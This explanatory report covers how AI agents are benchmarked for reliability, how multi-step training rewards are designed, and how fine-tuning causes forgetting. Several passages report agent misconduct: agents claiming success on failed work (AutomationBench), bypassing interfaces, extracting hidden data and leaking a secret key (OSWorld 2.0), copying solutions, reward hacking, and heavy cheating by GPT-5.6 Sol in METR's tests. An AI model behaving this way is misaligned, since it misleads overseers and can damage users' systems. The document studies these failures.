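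To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, C(c, k)/C(n, k). They then average this share over all tasks. For example, if an agent succeeds in seven of eight attempts at a task, 21 of the 28 possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 75%.

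The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. If an agent instead always completes 80% of the tasks and has a 50% chance of completing each of the others, its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is just over 80%. Real agents probably fall between these two cases, since repeated runs of a task often end the same way in METR's data.

Developers have begun to report how often models succeed on every one of several attempts. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard, this would imply about 91% accuracy per attempt. If they were not, the average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%.

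### Princeton's study of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It uses four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it withstands disturbances, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are.

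The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, with randomness in its word choice turned off where the model allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with a 20% chance of faults such as failed tool calls, and with changed names and data formats in the tools. They also asked each agent afterwards how confident it was, and used a language model to look for rule violations.

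These tests produced twelve measures. The ranges below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages each agent's scores over the two sets of tasks.

| Dimension | Measure (1 is best) | Lowest and highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome each time | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Same use of resources, such as time and money | 0.68–0.81 |
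| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when tool formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration: confidence matches accuracy on average | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination: more confidence in successes than in failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score: both of these together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67–0.99 |
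| | Mildness of violations | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because readers could miss rare disasters in a good average. Overall scores range from 0.69 to 0.87, a narrow spread for agents whose accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%.

Some of that narrowness comes from how the study defines consistency. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, but zero successes also score 1. The least accurate agent, with 16.7% accuracy, therefore has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the others. An employer would care more about pass^k, which can improve a great deal while outcome consistency hardly changes.

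The robustness results are more informative. For the six agents with the highest overall scores, tool faults reduced accuracy by at most 5%, while rewording the instructions reduced it by between 5% and 16%. One likely reason is that a tool that times out returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, whereas an agent that misunderstands a request gets no such signal. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and a few may have changed the meaning slightly. Rabanser and colleagues also caution that their faults and format changes are only a sample of what happens in practice.

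Predictability matters most to anyone deciding what to check. An agent that gets 80% of its tasks right and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it got wrong. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, and guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash is the most accurate of the 15 agents, at 80%, but its discrimination is only 0.54. Calibration has improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

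Princeton's *Provider* page for Google shows that models have improved unevenly. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy on GAIA rose from 46.7% to 79.2% and predictability from 0.64 to 0.80, while consistency rose only from 0.70 to 0.75. The newest models also break fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation for every model on the airline tasks.

Such figures are sensitive to flaws in scoring and test setup, as the study's history shows. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Readers then found that an error in the formula had scored every task with mixed results as zero. The researchers also discovered that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in their workspace or from copies on the web, and blocked access to both.

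Earlier research found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so only 26 remain. A wrong answer key can make an agent look overconfident when it is confident and right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original set and 71.8% on the remaining tasks, and its predictability rose from 0.56 to 0.78.

Rabanser and colleagues concede that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy were high enough, though they would want 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work. They don't believe a straight-line projection of their results, which reaches perfect reliability within about three years, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The tracker includes no models from the second half of 2026, so it cannot show whether the latest ones are better at detecting their own errors.

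### Operating a computer through its screen

Many programs can be used only through windows and menus, so another group of tests has agents work from screenshots. The first OSWorld, from 2024, has 369 tasks, which typically take a person about two minutes each. It is nearly saturated, with the best system at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, as saturated too, at least for specialized agents on simple tasks in one app.

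*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expenses claim. It has to read the company's policy, match receipts in an email account against bank charges, recover the employee's details from an old report, and revise the claim when a new email arrives halfway through. If the records contradict each other, it should ask the user. A language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts.

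The grader checks about 27 conditions per task. Epoch AI explains that an agent completes a task in full only if every condition holds, while the partial score gives credit for each condition met. At launch in June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, completing 20.6% of tasks in full and earning a partial score of 54.8%. On the tasks it did not complete in full, it earned about 43% of the credit on average, so it had usually done much of the work before it went wrong.

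The 72.6% that OpenAI later reported for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, so it should be compared with the earlier partial score of 54.8%. A model with that score could in principle have fully completed anywhere from none to 72.6% of the tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), kept by a company that sells a competing agent, lists a score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 but gives no full-completion rates. The closest comparison to the original full-completion rate of 20.6% is Steel.dev's listing for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 27.3% for full completion and 62.7% for partial completion with the same 500-step limit. Steel.dev warns that the setups behind its listed results differ. Partial scores have risen quickly, but progress in completing whole tasks is less well documented.

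Agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no agent in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. But even among tasks a person can do within half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. In one of these tasks, a person can easily close a pop-up window that keeps moving, but an agent working from a screenshot clicks where the button used to be.

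The XLANG team read the trajectories and found that agents could mostly operate the programs and write code, but were bad at keeping track of the job. In a purchasing task, agents kept following an earlier rule after a message had overridden it. When an application lacked financial evidence, weaker agents submitted the form incomplete instead of asking for the missing documents. Others lost details they had gathered hundreds of steps earlier, or noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes, even though these agents failed to finish at least four tasks in five.

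Only six of the 108 tasks depend on asking questions, so the evidence on that skill is thin. Ten involve information that changes during the work. These failures also come from models of early 2026, and higher partial scores since then suggest that some have become rarer. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that significant gaps between agents and people remain on long tasks in a newer test across six kinds of device and system.

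### Work across many applications

An agent doesn't need the screen when programs accept direct requests from other software. Shepard and Salimans built AutomationBench for Zapier, a company that connects business applications. In each task, the agent receives one instruction and works in a small simulated company. It searches the descriptions of about 500 functions in 47 applications and calls the ones it needs. It cannot ask anyone questions.

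Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an example in which the agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The records contain three companies with similar names, the currency table includes an outdated rate, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email. The agent must also message the support team because the parent company's account has an open, serious support case. The grader checks six conditions, including three that check that no wrong team was notified, and scores the task zero if any condition fails.

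In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. By September, Zapier reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in an announcement that eChai Ventures reposted. The latest results by department range from 43% in human resources, for GPT-6.2 Astra, to 68% in marketing and operations, for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures slightly overstate the models' performance because Zapier uses each model's best setting for each department, and changes to the tasks may account for some of the rise. Still, scores on few benchmarks of finished work have risen this much in seven months. Scores started low partly by design, because Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when models completed them too easily.

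On the benchmark's simple tasks, which had explicit instructions and no misleading records, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. On the regular tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12.8% when it had to search among Zapier's ready-made actions and 14.3% when it received only the ones it needed, so picking the wrong tool explained little of its failure. Hints about which functions to call and where to find the arguments raised even small models' scores to between 80% and 100%.

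Once they know what a job requires, the best models can usually write a valid call, choose from a short list of tools and retry after a fault. They still have trouble working out which records and rules apply. Agents gave up after one unsuccessful search, looked in the customer database for data that was in a spreadsheet, or processed most of a list and reported that they had finished. They seem less likely to continue for too long than to stop too early, since few attempts reached the limit of 50 steps.

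Agents also have difficulty following business rules. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports that every model broke them in an independent run in July. Among the leading models, the one with the fewest violations still averaged about one every two tasks. The run gives partial credit for the share of objectives an agent meets without breaking a rule, so its scores are higher than Zapier's. The best score in July was 48.6%. According to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, Gemini 4 Neon has since reached 79.3%. It meets 94% of the objectives if broken rules are ignored, so rule-breaking lowers its score by about 15 points. Some small, older models have no recorded violations, presumably because they change almost nothing.

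The finding most relevant to supervision is that agents usually claim success when they fail. In the April results, they did so in 72% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A business could manage an agent that failed half of the time if the agent reported its failures, because a person could take them over. If the agent reports failed work as successful, somebody has to check all of it. Higher completion rates reduce the number of failures but don't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

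### What simulated users and final states leave out

Simulated customers have their facts in order, answer at once and never mind another question, whereas real customers misremember order numbers, send a photograph instead of a description, or leave halfway through. Because τ-bench does not penalize questions, an agent that asks ten scores the same as one that asks two if both leave the database in the correct state. The language model playing the customer can also make mistakes that lower the agent's score. AutomationBench allows no questions, which penalizes an agent that would sensibly have checked with a colleague.

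An agent's final state shows little about how the agent reached it. On OSWorld 2.0, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 attempts, and in about 14% they extracted data that the application kept hidden. One agent successfully published a software project but included a secret key that it should have removed. Another, with 398 megabytes of disk space left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. The benchmark has a separate safety audit for such behaviour, but Snorkel AI explains that the result does not count towards the score.

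Newer tests check for more of this damage. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 555 tasks set in simulated customer-management systems, each specifying prohibited effects as well as intended ones. Still, a grader can check only for harms its author foresaw. Simulated companies are also reset for every task, so a wrong entry never causes errors in the next month's accounts, and an agent cannot use what it learns about one customer to help with the next.

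## Training experiments with rewards for multi-step tasks

Developers can use simulated shops and companies to train agents as well as to test them. A single score for a whole attempt gives little information about its individual steps, so researchers have tried to credit each step separately. Their experiments show how much agents gain from a better training signal and how much the results depend on the score being correct.

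### How a training run works

Researchers begin a training run by building environments. For a refund desk, they need a shop database that can be reset, a simulated customer and many tasks. Writing tasks by hand is slow, so researchers often generate them automatically. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on synthetic questions about a fixed collection of documents. Each question required facts from several documents, because an agent that could answer after one search would learn little about long tasks.

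The model then attempts each task several times. Tao and colleagues allowed eight attempts per question and up to 60 tool calls per attempt. At each turn the model wrote some reasoning and then searched, opened a document, looked for a phrase inside one, or answered. A checker scored each answer against the known one. A credit rule converted the scores into advantages, which the training procedure used to update the weights. The slightly changed model then started on the next batch of questions.

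The attempts take a lot of computation and time. The software set-up that Zhang mentions uses about 131,000 tokens per attempt, so a batch of 32 tasks with eight attempts each would use about 34 million tokens per update. Zhang adds that resetting an environment, for example by starting a browser or loading a code base, can take seconds to minutes, while a maths problem needs only a new prompt. Attempts that reach real services may also change things outside the experiment.

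Waiting for attempts to finish delays training, because each attempt is scored only at the end. Developers can reduce the machines' idle time by generating new attempts while updating the weights. Some attempts then come from an older version of the model, and the training procedure has to account for the difference.

Restoring the situation before a step and trying alternatives would measure the step's value directly, but it would require many extra attempts. Four continuations from each of 64 turns would add 256 partial attempts to every full one. Most methods researchers have tried on agents therefore estimate the value of steps from attempts the model has already made.

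### Marks from a judging model

One option is a process reward. The developer writes a rubric for good steps, or asks a second language model to mark them. If rₜ is the mark for turn t, T is the last turn and R is the score for the final result, then the return from turn t onwards is

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T + R

Training makes a turn more likely when its return is higher than expected. If an agent fails to complete a refund, a judge could still give it good marks for identifying the customer, Mei Davis, and fetching her order, and a bad mark for naming the wrong card.

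Zhang's survey describes several ways to score individual turns. In TARL, a language model judges every turn, and its developers report a pass rate on τ-bench more than 6% above strong baselines. They also mixed mathematics problems into the training, so the judge may not account for the whole gain. SWEET-RL gives its judge the correct answer and the rest of the trajectory, neither of which the agent can see. Another method uses automatic checks for turns with checkable results, such as database queries, and a judge for planning and communication. This combination did better than either checks or a judge alone.

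The weakness of a judge is that training pushes the model towards whatever the judge likes. Adding up marks also rewards padding. Suppose a judge gives three good steps a mark of 1 and the wrong card a mark of 0. The marks add up to 3, but two needless look-ups with good marks would raise the total to 5. Zhang describes a remedy called PURE, which researchers developed for mathematical reasoning. It values a step by the worst mark still to come:

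Vₜ = E[min(rₜ, rₜ₊₁, …, r_T)]

By this measure, the refund scores 0 no matter how many look-ups the agent adds before it names the card. The remedy still works only if the judge detects that the card is wrong. Chen and colleagues warn that training rewards and evaluations may share the same mistaken idea of progress, in which case the evaluation would not reveal the error.

### Progress towards a known answer

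TRACE gives credit to steps without a judge. During training, the developer knows the correct answer, y*. A frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref, measures how probable that answer is, given everything the agent has read so far. After k tool calls, with the transcript Sₖ, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens is

ℓₖ = (1/|y*|) × Σₜ log π_ref(y*ₜ | Sₖ, earlier answer tokens)

The remaining gap is dₖ = −ℓₖ + ε, where ε is a small constant (0.1 in training). The next tool call earns

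δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

Suppose the gap starts at 4. A search reduces it to 2, a second search changes nothing, and opening a document reduces it to 1. The three calls earn credit of about 0.69, 0 and 0.69. The total of log 4, or about 1.39, depends only on the first and last gaps, so the agent gains nothing by adding useless searches. A call that makes the answer less probable earns negative credit.

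A search often finds only a link, and the evidence appears when the agent opens it. TRACE therefore credits each call with a weighted average of the progress made by that call and the next two. Calls near the end of the attempt also receive some credit from the final score. TRACE then multiplies the turn's credit by 0.2 and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

TRACE adds its credit to the ordinary advantage, so a model can learn something even when all eight attempts in a group fail. Calls that brought the agent closer to the answer still receive positive credit.

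Tao and colleagues tested two models with 4 billion and 30 billion weights on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts in a fixed collection of documents. The comparison models trained on the same questions with the same tools, but with the outcome reward alone. TRACE raised the smaller model's accuracy from 30.0% to 35.6% and the larger one's from 36.4% to 42.6%. Averaged over four search benchmarks, the gains were 4.5 and 5.6 percentage points. With TRACE, the larger model did better after 160 updates than its comparison model did after 200.

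Most of these controlled comparisons used single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. Accuracy also depends on the amount of step credit. When Tao and colleagues gave it too much weight, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 31.1%. When they spread credit over too many later calls, it fell to 28.9%, which was lower than with the outcome reward alone.

### A copy of the model that has seen the answer

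Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBSD*, turned the question round. TRACE measures whether a step makes the answer more probable, while PBSD measures whether knowing the answer makes the step more probable. By Bayes' rule, the two ratios are equal for a whole trajectory τ and a question x:

p(y* | x, τ) / p(y* | x) = p(τ | x, y*) / p(τ | x)

The right-hand side is easier to calculate. The same model evaluates the attempt twice, once with the answer in its prompt and once without. The score for turn t, with action aₜ and history hₜ, is

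sₜ = log p(aₜ | hₜ, y*) − log p(aₜ | hₜ)

For example, if the answer is a village in Portugal, a copy given this answer will probably assign a higher probability to searching Portuguese parish records than the ordinary model does. The search then gets a positive score.

In most self-distillation of this kind, the model learns to imitate the copy with extra information. It may then pick up shortcuts that work only for someone who already knows the answer. Tian and colleagues use the comparison only to adjust the strength of the ordinary advantage, A:

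Aₜ = wₜ × A, with wₜ = 1 + sign(A) × clip(tanh(sₜ/0.1), −0.1, 0.1)

The weight stays between 0.9 and 1.1, and is 1 when the score is too close to zero. In the earlier case of one success in eight attempts, the advantages were +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. With the weight applied, a helpful step in the successful attempt gets at most +2.92, and an unhelpful one at least +2.39. In a failed attempt, even the most helpful step gets −0.34, so training discourages it only slightly less than the other steps. When every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are all zero and remain zero after weighting, so PBSD gets no training signal from that group.

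Tian and colleagues first trained a model with 30 billion weights to imitate about 7,500 search trajectories from another agent. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 575 new questions. The table compares the two methods with outcome-only GRPO. BrowseComp has the same kind of questions as BrowseComp-Plus, but agents search the live web.

| Method, model size and test | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | With step credit |
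|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, 4 billion, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| TRACE, 30 billion, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4% | 36.4% | 42.6% |
| PBSD, 30 billion, GAIA (text only) | 77.95% | 80.31% | 81.10% |
| PBSD, 30 billion, xBench-DeepSearch | 65.00% | 67.00% | 71.00% |
| PBSD, 30 billion, BrowseComp | 44.71% | 40.05% | 46.21% |

The outcome reward alone produced about four fifths of the improvement in the TRACE experiments, so a model can evidently learn a great deal about searching from a single pass-or-fail score.

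On BrowseComp, however, training with the outcome reward alone made the model worse. Tian and colleagues attribute this to BrowseComp's longer searches, in which the final score gives little guidance about each step. The test also allowed four times as much context as the training. This change may have contributed to the decline, since outcome-only training had improved accuracy from 29.83% to 32.33% on a sample of 300 BrowseComp questions.

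PBSD's advantage depends on careful tuning. Only two of the nine settings Tian and colleagues report beat GRPO on their 200 validation questions, although seven did on the 300 BrowseComp questions. Without one technical correction, validation accuracy fell to 27.75%, below the 31.75% the model had before reinforcement learning. Imitating the informed copy directly gave 33.25%, compared with 38.25% for GRPO and 40.87% for PBSD.

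Both methods require a known answer, and TRACE also requires it to be short. In the simulated shop, the correct refund call might serve as that answer, but a market analysis has no single correct text whose probability a model could measure.

Yin and colleagues need only a pass-or-fail score to assign credit. Their agent periodically summarizes its work and cites the turns that supplied important evidence. Training increases the credit for turns cited only in successful attempts and the penalty for turns cited only in failed ones. Comparing attempts guards against a model that cites everything. On BrowseComp-Plus, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 8.5 points with a model of 8 billion weights and by 5.6 points with one of 32 billion. The test had 83 questions, so the gains are about seven and five questions.

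### How training can discourage tool use

Outcome rewards can also damage the skill they are meant to train. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a small model that learned to solve math problems by writing and running code. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. It kept calling the tool about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

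The paper attributes the decline to the length and content of failed attempts. Suppose five of eight attempts succeed, each with three turns of 40 tool-call tokens, while the three failed attempts each have five turns of 80. Each group then has 15 turns, and because the study's training method averages rewards over turns, the advantages are +1 for successful attempts and −1 for failed ones. Successful attempts contribute 600 tool-call tokens with positive credit and failed attempts contribute 1,200 with negative credit, so on balance training discourages tool calls even though most attempts succeeded.

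The general formula for the net credit is

C_tool = (Mσ/N) × (m⁺ − m⁻)

Here M is the number of turns, N is the number of tokens the model wrote, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over turns. The symbols m⁺ and m⁻ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in successful and failed attempts. The net credit is negative whenever m⁻ is larger than m⁺.

Long failed attempts make this worse because the update gives every token the same weight, so a long attempt has more influence than a short one. In 73.6% of batches, net credit for tool calls was negative under this weighting but would have been positive if attempts had been weighted equally. Retries add to the problem because the model tended to call the tool again after an error, and training penalized even a successful retry if the final answer was wrong.

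That matters for autonomy because the agents in OSWorld 2.0 put little effort into recovering from their errors, and this kind of training could contribute to this behaviour. But the experiments used models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters and attempts of at most six turns, so they don't show that the largest models have the same problem.

The paper's correction, called TACA, has three parts. The first adds a constant to the advantage of every tool-call token if the average of those advantages is negative. In the example above, the average is −1/3, so adding 1/3 changes the advantages from +1 and −1 to about +1.33 and −0.67 and brings the net credit to zero. Calls in successful attempts still get more credit than calls in failed ones.

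The second part compares attempts that used a tool with attempts at the same problem that did not. It adjusts the credit for the decision to call the tool by

U = n/(n + η) × (mean reward with tools − mean reward without)

where n is the size of the smaller group and η reduces the adjustment when there are few examples. If the model does better without tools on a certain problem, U is negative and favours a direct answer. The third part stores tool calls from successful attempts and trains the model to reproduce them in later updates.

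For the model with 3 billion weights, TACA raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.90% to 43.51%. The other three models gained between 1.6 and 4.6 points. In a separate training run on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. Removing any one of TACA's three parts lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by about 3 points, so each part seems to contribute.

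Giving credit to individual steps doesn't always help. GiGPO does this by comparing actions from different attempts in the same situation. It raised success on WebShop to 65.0%, but on BrowseComp-Plus it did worse than outcome-only GRPO for both models that Tao and colleagues trained. This could be because shopping attempts often return to the same page, while two long searches may rarely reach the same point.

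### Training on longer attempts

According to Zhang's survey, researchers had tested credit-assignment methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns. Software agents routinely need 50 to 100 turns or more, and Zhang suspects that even assigning credit to each turn will become too costly and unreliable at greater lengths. He expects methods that divide the work into levels, such as stages and the steps within them, to do better, but has no direct test of this.

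The newer search experiments allow longer attempts. TRACE permits up to 60 tool calls and PBSD up to 300 turns, though many attempts may end much earlier. PBSD's training used a context of 64,000 tokens. An attempt that used all 300 turns and kept everything in context would have only about 210 tokens per turn for the model's writing and the web pages together, so few training attempts can have come near 300 turns unless the harness discarded old material.

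Longer searches are also an easier case than many other long jobs. Reading a page changes nothing, so a search agent that follows a bad lead can usually go back and try another. An agent that enters a wrong figure in a company's accounts may have to find and correct everything the error affected. Good results on long searches therefore do not show that the same credit rules would work for jobs where mistakes have lasting effects.

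### What a checker can and cannot score

All these methods depend on the final score. Software tasks suit this training because a developer can run the same tests on every attempt at little cost, however the agent wrote the code.

Negotiation is much harder to score. When an agent agrees on a price with a supplier, whether the price was good depends on what the supplier would have accepted, which may remain unknown. The effect on the relationship may appear only when the contract comes up for renewal. A simulated supplier can provide immediate scores, but the agent may learn tactics that work only in the simulation. Professional judgement is also hard to score because two experts may disagree about the right decision. Zhang regards credit assignment under such uncertain rewards as largely unsolved.

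Even software tests can be wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix real problems in software projects, and tests are used to judge whether each fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which it chose because models found them hard. That still means about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set, had faulty tests. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the set was invalid. OpenAI had created the Verified set partly to remove impossible tasks, so its findings show how hard it is to write fair tests for other people's software.

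Another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, had similar faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI found some tasks too strict, too vague or misleading. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of working them out. Tests can therefore fail good work and pass work that doesn't demonstrate the skill. Epoch AI adds that code that passes every test may still introduce new bugs.

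If a developer trains on such tests, the effect depends on whether the errors are random. Let f⁻ be the chance that the checker rejects a correct result and f⁺ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The difference in expected reward between correct and wrong work is

(1 − f⁻) − f⁺

With no errors, the difference is 1. With f⁻ at 20% and f⁺ at 10%, it falls to 0.7. The signal still points in the right direction, but the model needs roughly twice as many attempts to learn the same thing.

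Systematic errors are worse. If a test requires a function name that the request never mentioned, training rewards models for guessing the name. Training also rewards models for finding loopholes in a test, which is called reward hacking, and more training makes them better at it. Assigning credit to individual steps can't prevent this when the credit comes from the same faulty score.

### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

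Cheating can make it almost impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World gives the model's 50% time horizon under that scoring rule and two others.

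| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | about 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes much of the evidence from the longest tasks, so it doesn't solve the problem. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

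The lowest figure is useful for someone who wants to delegate work, since an employer would reject work obtained by cheating. But it may understate what the model could do within the rules, because an agent that used a loophole might have solved the task without it. The result also depends on which cheating METR detected, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication.

The measurement doesn't show why GPT-5.6 Sol cheats. Training on scores with loopholes is a natural explanation, but testing it would require access to the training or an experiment that trains similar models with and without such loopholes. Whatever the cause, cheating creates work for a supervisor, because a passing test no longer shows that the agent did the job and someone has to check how it passed.

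### Transfer to other tools and jobs

Developers can't build an environment and a reliable checker for every job, so they have to hope that agents trained on some tasks will also improve at others, especially those that nobody can score directly.

The search experiments provide some evidence for this. TRACE's agents trained only on a fixed collection of documents, but they improved when tested with a live search engine. The larger model's accuracy rose from 34.1% to 52.0% on GAIA and from 20.0% to 45.0% on xBench-DeepSearch, whose questions are in Chinese. Training with outcome rewards alone also raised these scores, to 45.6% and 37.0%, so the transfer does not depend on credit for individual steps. Yin and colleagues also trained agents on fixed documents and tested them with live search. Their agents beat the strongest alternatives by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch.

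The transfer was incomplete, though. TRACE's larger model scored 42.6% on BrowseComp-Plus but only 12.9% on BrowseComp. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent of the same size, scored about 44% on both. The comparison is rough, because Tongyi DeepResearch was trained differently and may have used a different harness, but it suggests that the live web need not be so much harder. TRACE's agent probably learned some skills that work best with the documents and search engine it trained on.

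In these search tests, the documents and sometimes the language changed, but the agent still looked for facts with much the same tools. TACA's experiments on programming and online shopping don't test transfer either, because the researchers trained a separate model for each.

Tests of the leading models indirectly suggest that the basic skill of calling tools carries over well to unfamiliar ones. Agents wrote valid calls in AutomationBench, and several kept their accuracy in the Princeton study when tool formats changed. However, the models' developers may have trained them on similar applications.

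Competence at whole jobs seems to carry over less well, judging by METR's time horizons, which are far shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for coding. The models had presumably been trained much more on code, which evidently did not make them equally good at using a screen.

A direct experiment would train an agent on one job, such as processing refunds, and test it on another with different tools and rules, such as changing airline bookings. Researchers could compare its improvement with that of an agent trained on bookings. If the first agent improved nearly as much, developers could train on jobs that are easy to check and expect much of the skill to carry over. If it improved little, each new job would need its own environment and checker, and work that is hard to check, such as negotiation, would remain hard to train for.

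## Experiments that update a model's weights after release

If the shop trained the rule about leaking bottles into its agent's weights, every later session could use it without a note in the context. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which someone collects recent conversations, corrects the ones that went wrong, and trains the model to write the same tokens in the same situations. This procedure doesn't protect the model's other abilities.

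### How much plain fine-tuning forgets

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. Each update used many paraphrases of a single fact, roughly as an agent might learn from one correction. Updating all the weights lowered the model's score by 89% on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that were not part of the training.

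That is a severe case. The model was small, its training was unusually narrow, and it had little measured ability to begin with, scoring about 0.14 out of 1 under settings that barely changed it. Losses also differ between models. *From Weights to Features* (2026) reports retention scores, where 1 means no loss, of 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 for a Gemma model after fine-tuning without protection.

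Fine-tuning can even damage the skill it is supposed to teach. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) took a model that normally reasons at length and fine-tuned it on medical questions with answers but no reasoning. Its accuracy on such questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, because it had learned to respond briefly like the data. Many business records also leave out the reasoning. For example, they show that somebody approved a refund but not why.

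### Old examples and added weights

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes earlier examples into the new training. For comparison, *UniMem* (2026) uses a typical version in which tasks arrive in blocks of ten and, from the second block on, 10% of the training examples come from earlier blocks.

*Replay on Demand* (2026) trains the model on old examples only when its loss on them, compared with the original model's, indicates forgetting. This led to much less forgetting than training without replay. In some tests, however, loss was a less reliable sign of forgetting, particularly for reasoning skills. An agent might therefore become worse at planning while still predicting old text well.

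Lin and colleagues object that replay becomes less practical as a model gains experience, because it has more to rehearse. After 100 blocks of 200 examples, if the next block had 20 places for replay, each of the roughly 20,000 old examples would have about one chance in a thousand of appearing in it. A shop that rents its model has a further problem, because it can replay its own conversations but not the data that the developer used to teach the model everything else.

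Another option is to freeze the original weights and train a small addition. The most common version, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are long, thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and B has 32 columns, the addition contains about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Removing it restores the original model exactly, but while it is in place it affects every input. In the trivia experiment, LoRA still cost the model 71% of its NaturalQuestions score.

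A developer can also penalize changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, a method called elastic weight consolidation. On Llama-3.1-8B it raised retention to 0.973, but the model learned less than with any other method in the comparison, and its overall score was only 0.008 higher than with unprotected fine-tuning. Retention alone is a poor measure because a model that learned nothing would have perfect retention.

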